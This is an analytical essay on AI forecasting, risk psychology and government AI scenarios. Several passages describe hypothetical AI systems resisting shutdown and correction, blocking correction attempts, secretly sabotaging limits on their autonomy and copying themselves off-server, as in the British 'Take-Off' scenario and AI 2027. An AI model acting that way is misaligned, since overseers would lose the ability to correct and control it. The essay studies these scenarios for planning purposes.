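Some forecasts about AI can now be checked, and most of those that missed underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

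The newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and the model solved five. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

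In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and in November 2026, about 14 months after the survey, Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude.

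The 60 percent forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, but the 10 percent forecast looks too low. The low forecast was partly due to the question's rules. The answer counts as yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports that someone has found a solution. The institute also waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many of the forecasters with low estimates said that this made 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. Others misjudged the technology, thinking that these problems needed a kind of creativity that current AI lacked, or an entirely new AI design.

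A single event provides very little evidence about calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time, and checking that takes dozens of forecasts. The proof would be unsurprising whether the true chance by 2040 was 60 percent or 99 percent. Even the 10 percent forecast could have been reasonable, because if ten independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65 percent.

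The proof does help to compare forecasters. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, and another quarter had given 10 percent or less. Someone who in 2025 equally trusted an expert at 50 percent and an expert at 10 percent should now trust the first five times as much as the second on this kind of question. The misses on other tests strengthen the case, although they are not independent, since they all result from the same general speed-up in AI.

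The proof also makes the economists' slow scenario for 2030 already look wrong for mathematics. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people. Ruling out that scenario and leaving the other two in proportion would raise the economists' chance of rapid progress from 14 to 23 percent. It is too early to rule it out, because the scenarios also cover robots, writing and office work.

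None of this shows that forecasters have underestimated the danger. The tournament's participants didn't underestimate every technology, since they were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who predicts benchmark results well can still be wrong about whether capable AI would have the goal of harming people, or the ability to do it.

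### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They object to assigning a probability to an unprecedented catastrophe. Narayanan does not object to AI forecasting in general, since he co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on the expert panel.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability of AI catastrophe to someone who doubts it. There are no past cases to count, and nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the well-tested physics that astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. The forecaster has only personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a percentage makes it look more reliable than it is.

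A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate, because rare events provide little evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The chance of this outcome is 37 percent if the forecaster was right and 90 percent if the true risks were ten times smaller. Even 100 results would therefore be only weak evidence that the forecaster overestimates risks, and there will never be 100 results for human extinction from AI.

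Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that are compatible with a wide range of risk estimates and worth having even if the risk is negligible.

Work by Molly Hickman of the Forecasting Research Institute with Rosenberg and colleagues suggests that probability estimates can be useful even when nobody knows the true probability. The estimates helped the researchers discover that sceptics and people more worried about extinction from AI disagreed mainly about timing, and that near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would hardly change anyone's mind about extinction. They also found that both sides would treat an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown as important evidence. A government could fund tests for that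 without deciding who is right. Much of this would have stayed hidden if people had only called the risk "low" or "serious". Several of the sceptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of disaster.

That sceptic goes too far, since a very expensive policy could be worthwhile if the risk is 25 percent and wasteful if it is 1 percent. But a government that rejects restrictions because the risk is speculative is still acting as though the risk is small, and it should be willing to say how small. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are imprecise. Given the results of the experiment with the graduates, a survey median multiplied by eight billion lives should not be used to set a budget.

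Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two. They would use forecasts to choose which scenarios deserve a plan, and would ask forecasters how the odds change under different policies. This works well for inexpensive measures, which are worthwhile at almost any of the probabilities in this section, but it is less decisive for costly ones. In the invented example of a government with three plans, building capacity was the best choice if the chance of the dangerous future was between about 3 and 42 percent. If the government used the tournament's catastrophe estimates for that chance, the plan would be justified at the AI experts' 12 percent but not at the superforecasters' 2.13 percent.

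## What experiments show about rare risks and vivid stories

If a government accepts the superforecasters' 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, its officials and voters still have to decide how much weight to give it. People rarely weigh small probabilities in proportion to their size. They may give a risk several times the weight it deserves or ignore it, depending partly on how they learned about it. A vivid story can also raise their estimate of the probability, which is a problem for planners who rely on stories to think about events that have never happened.

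In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, Barberis separates judging how probable a rare event is from deciding how much weight to give it in a choice. Many people would pay $5 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000, and would also pay $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000. They know the odds, so they are giving the unlikely outcome extra weight rather than overestimating its probability. Overestimating a risk is a mistake, but it is less clear that giving it extra weight is one.

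### How much weight a small probability gets

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose between gambles. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) published, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a gamble with a single possible loss, the weight is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / [*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ]^(1/δ),

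where *p* is the probability of the loss and δ controls how far the weight departs from it. If δ is 1, the two are equal. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts, and the median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69.

For a 5 percent chance of a loss, 0.05^0.69 is about 0.127 and 0.95^0.69 is about 0.965. Their sum, 1.092, raised to the power 1/0.69 is about 1.136. Dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives a weight of about 11 percent, more than double the probability. The students' answers show the same tendency. The median student treated a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, although the expected loss was only $4. The students gave high probabilities too little weight, treating a 95 percent chance of losing $100 as no worse than a sure loss of $84.

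The weight people give a probability rises steeply near zero and more slowly in the middle. Eliminating a 5 percent risk reduces its weight by 11 percentage points, while cutting a risk from 30 to 25 percent reduces its weight by only about 3. The two improvements have the same expected value. This matters for AI because no known safety measure is sure to eliminate the danger, and people may undervalue measures that only reduce it and overvalue a promise of complete safety.

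Prospect theory's formula for weighting probabilities fits reasonably well between 5 and 95 percent. For a loss with a one-in-a-million chance, it would give a weight about 70 times the actual probability, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The theory therefore can't predict whether someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will overreact to the risk or disregard it.

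### Learning the odds from experience

The students in that experiment knew the odds, but outside the laboratory people often have to learn them from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations using 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of pairs of options, such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each option, and each press drew an outcome from that button's option. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

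Sixty-four percent of the students who read the odds chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had sampled. The rest of the students who had sampled took the gamble, although its expected loss was slightly larger. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who sampled generally chose as if they gave rare events too little weight, whether the events were good or bad.

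Most participants had stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses per problem, or about seven per option. Someone who presses seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10 percent probability. Barberis notes that unlucky samples explain only part of the effect. The effect also looks smaller in later work. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average gap of about 19 percentage points when one option is safe and 7 when both are risky.

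The worst possible loss in the Technion experiment was 64 cents, so the results may not apply to human extinction. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* points out that researchers have generally studied responses to rare outcomes separately from responses to extreme ones, though the events people worry about are often both.

### Whether AI risk is described or experienced

People know about the danger of an AI catastrophe only from descriptions, since nobody has lived through one. Prospect theory would suggest that they give the danger too much weight, but participants in prospect theory experiments were told reliable odds, which nobody can provide for AI. Hertwig and Wulff treat dangers with neither experience nor known probabilities as a separate case, and say that research on the gap between description and experience does not cover this case.

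People also become less cautious after years without a catastrophe, often more than they should. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans learned to mostly ignore them. But the public responded quickly to Covid-19, probably because a badly handled outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had frightened the country in 2015. Hertwig and Wulff also describe a study of 1,300 settlements hit by major floods. People moved to safer ground afterwards, but by the second generation they were moving back towards the river.

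ChatGPT has been available for four years without an AI catastrophe. As with other rare disasters, a few years without one provide little evidence about the true risk. Even if the risk had been 10 percent a year, there would have been a 66 percent chance of no catastrophe over those four years. The systems of those years were also weaker than the ones that worry people most, so their safety record is poor evidence about the risk from later systems.

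Warnings seem to have more influence at the start of a series of decisions than after people have taken the risk several times without harm (Hertwig and Wulff). A warning about AI agents may therefore have the most effect before a company gives the agents access to its accounts, and much less after a year of use without problems.

### Risks too small to notice

Purchases of flood and earthquake insurance give evidence from outside the laboratory. Kunreuther (2015), in *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events*, reports that 22.4 percent of homes in the Californian counties affected by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake had earthquake insurance just before it, and 36.6 percent had it four years later. By the time Kunreuther was writing, California had gone two decades without a severe earthquake, and only about 10 percent of homeowners in its seismic areas had earthquake insurance.

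Flood insurance follows a similar pattern. Americans bought 841,000 new policies from the national flood programme in 2001. Only 73 percent of them were still in force after one year, 49 percent after two and 20 percent after eight. Some buyers had moved house, but people stayed in a home for seven years on average, longer than the typical policy lasted. Kunreuther thinks many buyers saw insurance as an investment and felt they had wasted their money if they never made a claim.

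Professionals can react the same way. Before September 11, 2001, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover, or $1 for every $6,000. Afterwards, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, or $1 for every $22. That price would match the expected loss if an attack were likely about once in 22 years. The price per dollar of cover had risen nearly 300-fold. This probably overstates how much the insurers changed their minds, since the global reinsurers who normally share such risks had withdrawn, but it is hard to believe that the true risk had risen as much.

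If governments behave like these homeowners and insurers, they will do too little about AI until something goes badly wrong, then spend heavily on preventing a repeat. Deciding in advance which events would trigger a response could help, because officials would commit to that response before an accident frightened them or a decade without one made them complacent.

People may underinsure because they treat any risk below some threshold as zero. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The paper suggests that either people ignore losses below a threshold probability, or each extra dollar lost hurts them less than the last. If the threshold explanation is right, ordinary thresholds are far higher than the one the philosopher Bradley Monton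 recommends. A homeowner who ignores a 1 percent yearly risk of flooding dismisses a probability about 20 trillion times as large as Monton's threshold.

*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) shows that even sensible people might neglect a rare risk, because finding out its true probability takes time and effort. Suppose a flood insurance policy is worth $50 more to a family than it costs, but the family would have to spend a weekend studying flood maps to discover this. The family may reasonably not bother. A minister with ten urgent problems might neglect AI risks for the same reason, in which case a short, credible briefing would do more good than a frightening one.

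Describing the risk over a longer period may also get it past the threshold. A 1 percent yearly chance of a flood amounts to a 26 percent chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) found in six experiments with real payments that giving people the cumulative figure made them more likely to pay for protection. The effect lasted when people decided repeatedly and saw the results each time. But they became less sensitive to the size of the probability as the period got longer.

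Forecasts about AI often cover long periods. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which is about 0.04 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Many people who would worry about the first figure would ignore the second. The yearly figure may also mislead them, because the danger could be concentrated in the few years when people first build systems they can't control.

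### What picturing an event does to its probability

Planners often ask people to picture a danger so that they will take it seriously, but picturing it can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the candidates (Carroll, 1978).

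Explaining an event can have the same effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained how it might have led to a later event, such as suicide. They then rated that event as more likely, although they knew the researchers had no information about what happened to the patient.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that asking people to imagine committing an armed robbery and being arrested for it made them think this was more likely to happen to them. The researchers also measured behavior, which most studies of this kind leave out. Some householders in Arizona heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 47 percent of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who only heard about the benefits.

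The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman apply it to an adventurous expedition. People judge the risk by imagining difficulties the party could not cope with, so a vivid list of them can make a fairly safe trip seem very dangerous, while a dangerous trip can seem safe if the real dangers are hard to think of. Barberis suggests that this kind of underestimate helps explain why few people expected the 2008 financial crisis, since they could not easily recall similar conditions leading to a collapse.

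Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) had students imagine catching a disease. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine them thought the disease *less* likely than students who had only read the description. Asking people to imagine an AI catastrophe could therefore lower their estimates of its probability if they find it hard to picture. A robot army is much easier to picture than a gradual loss of influence over the economy, but that doesn't make it more probable.

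### Why detail makes a story convincing

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

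The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a cause. When people read a bare prediction, they have to work out how the event might happen, and if they can't, they judge it unlikely. Details explain how it could happen, but each one is another thing that has to be true. Suppose a story about an AI system escaping from its developers has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole story has only a 26 percent chance of happening, even though every step seems likely.

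Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. If they divide a catastrophe into ten steps and give each a 50 percent chance, the combined probability is about 0.1 percent. That figure is too low if AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways, or if the steps tend to happen together and the sceptics treated them as independent. The probability of one detailed story is a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe, and setting an upper limit would require a complete list of possible routes.

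*Judgment under Uncertainty* describes a related error in betting. People most liked a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90 percent red. This bet had a 48 percent chance of winning. Their second choice was a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, which had a 50 percent chance. They least liked a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, again with replacement, from a bag that was 10 percent red, although it had the best chance, 52 percent. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people are too optimistic about plans in which every step must work, and too relaxed about complex systems in which any one of many parts could fail. People may therefore put too much trust in a detailed story of an AI takeover and also in a company's detailed plan for preventing one.

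The conjunction fallacy depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a fictional woman with a history of political activism, and most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, and far fewer people made the mistake. AI forecasters could likewise ask how many of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and then how many of those contain a particular kind.

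People can also judge a general danger to be more likely when it is broken into specific ones. In Hertwig and Wulff's example, a warning about passive smoking would seem more alarming if it listed lung cancer, heart disease and asthma attacks instead of only "health risks". The list may remind people of real dangers they had overlooked, so a higher estimate is not always less accurate. It is clearly wrong only when the numbers are inconsistent with each other.

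In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied experts' political predictions for two decades, describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As they thought about how each future might come about, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough to compensate, so the probabilities of futures that could not happen together added up to more than one. The flexible thinkers Tetlock calls foxes usually forecast better than experts committed to one big theory, but they were the worst affected here because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true.

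Suppose officials study three incompatible futures for AI and give them probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 percent. Dividing each number by 1.5 gives 40, 33 and 27 percent, which sum to 100, but it doesn't show which story led them to overestimate its probability, or whether they left out a dull fourth future in which little happens. It would be safer to record probabilities before the exercise and require anyone who later changes one to name the new fact or argument that justifies the change.

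### What arguments about AI do to people's estimates

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

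About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

| How much people said they already knew | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
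|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers had heard fewer of the arguments before. But the expert result depends on only two people, and the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, which might have changed how much people thought they had known. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they had spent an hour with a persuasive speaker and could guess what the organisers expected. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50 percent.

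The survey is also poorly suited to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. The lowest of its seven ranges was "under 5 percent", so someone who moved from 0.1 to 4 percent would have counted as unchanged, even though a fortyfold increase could change which precautions are worth taking.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested written arguments on people who work with AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. Three passages were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a control, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe.

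Concern rose slightly, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect. Even Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future had about the same effect as the magazine article. This may show that experts have settled views, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. With so few, Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Someone who reads for five minutes may also react less than someone who listens to an argument for an hour, so this result doesn't contradict the one from Harvard.

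The experts in Field's survey were more divided than hostile on catastrophic risks. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, 43 percent thought people generally overstated them. Only 21 percent knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Experts who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried may also read more about safety, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

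### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that stories about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five news headlines, with short introductions, on one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.

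The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is roughly equivalent to a quarter of participants moving up by one point. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the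 other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

This is much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey, because the researchers assigned the headlines at random and repeated the test. But it measures only how people felt just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't show how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, a regulator that assigns more of its investigators to extinction risk has fewer left to work on bias.

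All three AI studies mainly measured what people said that day, and none shows whether anyone later behaved differently. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter learned more about the effects of imagination by checking who bought cable television. Researchers could do the same for AI by giving randomly chosen officials a scenario to read and checking a year later whether they had funded a test or rehearsed a shutdown.

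## Written scenarios and how governments and researchers use them

Governments already give officials scenarios about AI to read, although none seems to have run a trial of that kind. The method began in military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote imaginary sequences of events to explore how a nuclear war might start and what leaders could do at each step. The oil company Shell adopted the method around 1970, and a team led by Pierre Wack described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price rose sharply. This happened in October 1973 and made scenario planning famous, though Wack later wrote that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had been acting on the scenarios beforehand.

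### Three ways to build a scenario

The simplest method combines possible outcomes of two uncertain factors. Suppose a health service plans to let AI agents book its appointments and to lay off the staff who do this now. Its planners might ask how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to control it reliably.

| | Control is reliable | Control is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Agents handle simple bookings, and the savings are small | Agents sometimes cancel the wrong appointments, and the remaining staff correct them |
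| Rapid progress | Agents run nearly all bookings, and the savings are large | Agents run nearly all bookings and block attempts to correct them, and nobody remembers the old system |

The plan works tolerably in three of the four futures and fails in the fourth. The health service could protect itself by keeping a few trained staff and practising once a year without the agents, which would cost little in the other three.

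Scenarios built on only two factors leave out much that matters, such as who owns the AI and whether rival countries cooperate. Planners can include more factors by listing every combination of them and discarding those that make no sense. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the British office did this for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Five factors with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

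The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cut a list of 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations of answers. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of them, or 128, so a few judgements about pairs eliminate most of the combinations. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the think tank discarded futures in which the United States and China race each other but AI can't yet automate AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority until it could. But governments might race because they expect AI to gain that ability.

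The think tank also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. This is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for testing a plan, but it means readers can't treat the share of scenarios that contain a danger as the probability of that danger.

A third method is to write one detailed history, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues did in *AI 2027* (2025). A history can show the timing of events, which a table doesn't show. For example, it may matter a great deal whether a government learns about a dangerous system before or after a foreign spy copies it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, accepts that so much detail makes the story less likely to come true, but thinks specific claims are worth working through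 even when they are improbable.

### What the British, European and Canadian sets contain

The 2026 British edition keeps the structure of the first but separates job losses from the adoption of AI, for a total of six factors. The Government Office for Science wants all departments to use its five scenarios as a shared baseline. This would stop each department from picking whichever future suits its existing plans, but if the scenarios leave out something important, every department will plan without it.

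The Canadian scenarios come from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives took part, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The European set, in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

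| Set | Purpose | Method | Probabilities | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Testing policies in every department | Six factors, workshops and expert review | Outside its scope | By 2030 an AI with hidden goals controls critical systems, with a possible threat to human existence by 2040 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Helping policymakers find plans that work in many futures | Nine yes-or-no questions, grouped by speed and by concentration of power | None | Extends to an intelligence explosion, with a warning that people could lose control |
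| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Exposing neglected security risks | Three factors and a workshop | None, though they call a halt in progress unlikely | Uncontrollable superintelligence threatens humanity's existence |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Predicting accurately and provoking debate | One history with two endings | Separate forecasts of key dates | AI kills nearly everyone |

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers have to supply their own. Someone who sees five scenarios may give each a 20 percent chance without noticing, or may plan for the middle ones because they seem moderate. Sarma and colleagues warn against building plans around comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and think planning for harder futures often produces tools that also help in easier ones. A department could keep the British scenarios as they are and still ask how likely the worst one would have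 to be before a precaution was worth taking.

The official British scenarios describe the extreme case fairly frankly. In the harshest, Take-Off, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training, controls critical systems and secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Its operators dismiss the warnings because they are in an arms race.

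However, the main story stops in 2030, before the system does anything catastrophic. The scenario mentions the possible threat to human existence in one sentence of a short outlook to 2040, before turning to people misusing AI. A department that tests its policies against the 2030 story would have to think about mass unemployment and unreliable systems, but not about what to do during a catastrophe. The office plays down this outcome, though its summary acknowledges that AI could cause existential harm if governments do nothing.

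The Canadian exercise included a separate scenario for the extreme case, called Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence). Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that no one develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. But a think tank published the report, with a note that its contents don't necessarily represent the views of the participants or their organisations. This let the Canadian government help explore the possibility of extinction without taking a position on it. If other governments do the same, outsiders who read only official publications will underestimate how much officials have thought about the worst case.

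The mild scenarios need as much attention as the extreme ones because they are going out of date quickly. In the two slowest British scenarios, AI in 2030 still has trouble producing novel insights. Less than six months after the office published them, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. In the European scenario called Plateau, progress in AI levels off by late 2026, which has not happened. A department that still uses these scenarios as its cautious case may be planning for less capable AI than already exists.

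Agreement between the sets of scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems. The Centre for Future Generations exchanged ideas with the *AI 2027* team and drew on an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led that team. The Canadian report also cites *AI 2027*. Some of the resemblance between their worst cases probably comes from a small group of people reading one another's work.

### How AI 2027 came about

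Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step before they answer. For the new scenario, he and his colleagues wrote the story up to mid-2025, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result in livelier prose.

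*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and in 2027 the company's researchers find evidence that their best system is working towards goals of its own. In the first ending, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. A more hopeful ending, written later, starts from roughly the same point, but the company slows down and builds systems that people can control.

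Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy and call the scenario their best guess. They also compare it to US military war games about Taiwan, which are useful even if such a war is unlikely. Events can test the scenario's accuracy but not its usefulness as an exercise.

The title has added to the confusion. When the scenario came out, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 a 15 percent chance and 2029 a 10 percent chance, and spreads the remaining 55 percent over later years, with less for each successive year. The forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but they think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

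### The argument about the curve

The main technical criticism concerned the model behind the dates, which relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version of the model, the horizon grows faster than exponentially because each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and the one after that about 3.65. All the doubling times together add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

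Suppose AI needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, to take over coding. If the horizon grows faster than exponentially, a model that starts at 15 minutes gets there after about 28 months, and a model that starts at 15 seconds, one-sixtieth of that, gets there only eight months later. With ordinary exponential growth, the gap would be 27 months. Under the faster curve, the date therefore depends much less on what AI can do today than on the assumed shape of the trend.

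Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, largely accept this criticism. They concede that their original method has "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about how far the trend will bend upwards. They now combine it with two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

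In a simple version of the second method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. If programmers are only 1.2 times as fast today, the gain starts at 0.2 and the date is about a year later.

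All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all of them, and the AI Futures Project, the group's research organisation, admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The first model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland hadn't fully trusted it and moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.

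### Which of its predictions have held

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the group's August update compare the scenario with what actually happened. The table gives some of the clearest results.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| In 2025, general assistants are unreliable, while coding agents begin to change programming | Broadly correct |
| By mid-2025, AI scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | The best score was 74.5 percent |
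| The leading company reaches $18 billion in annual revenue in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value in October |
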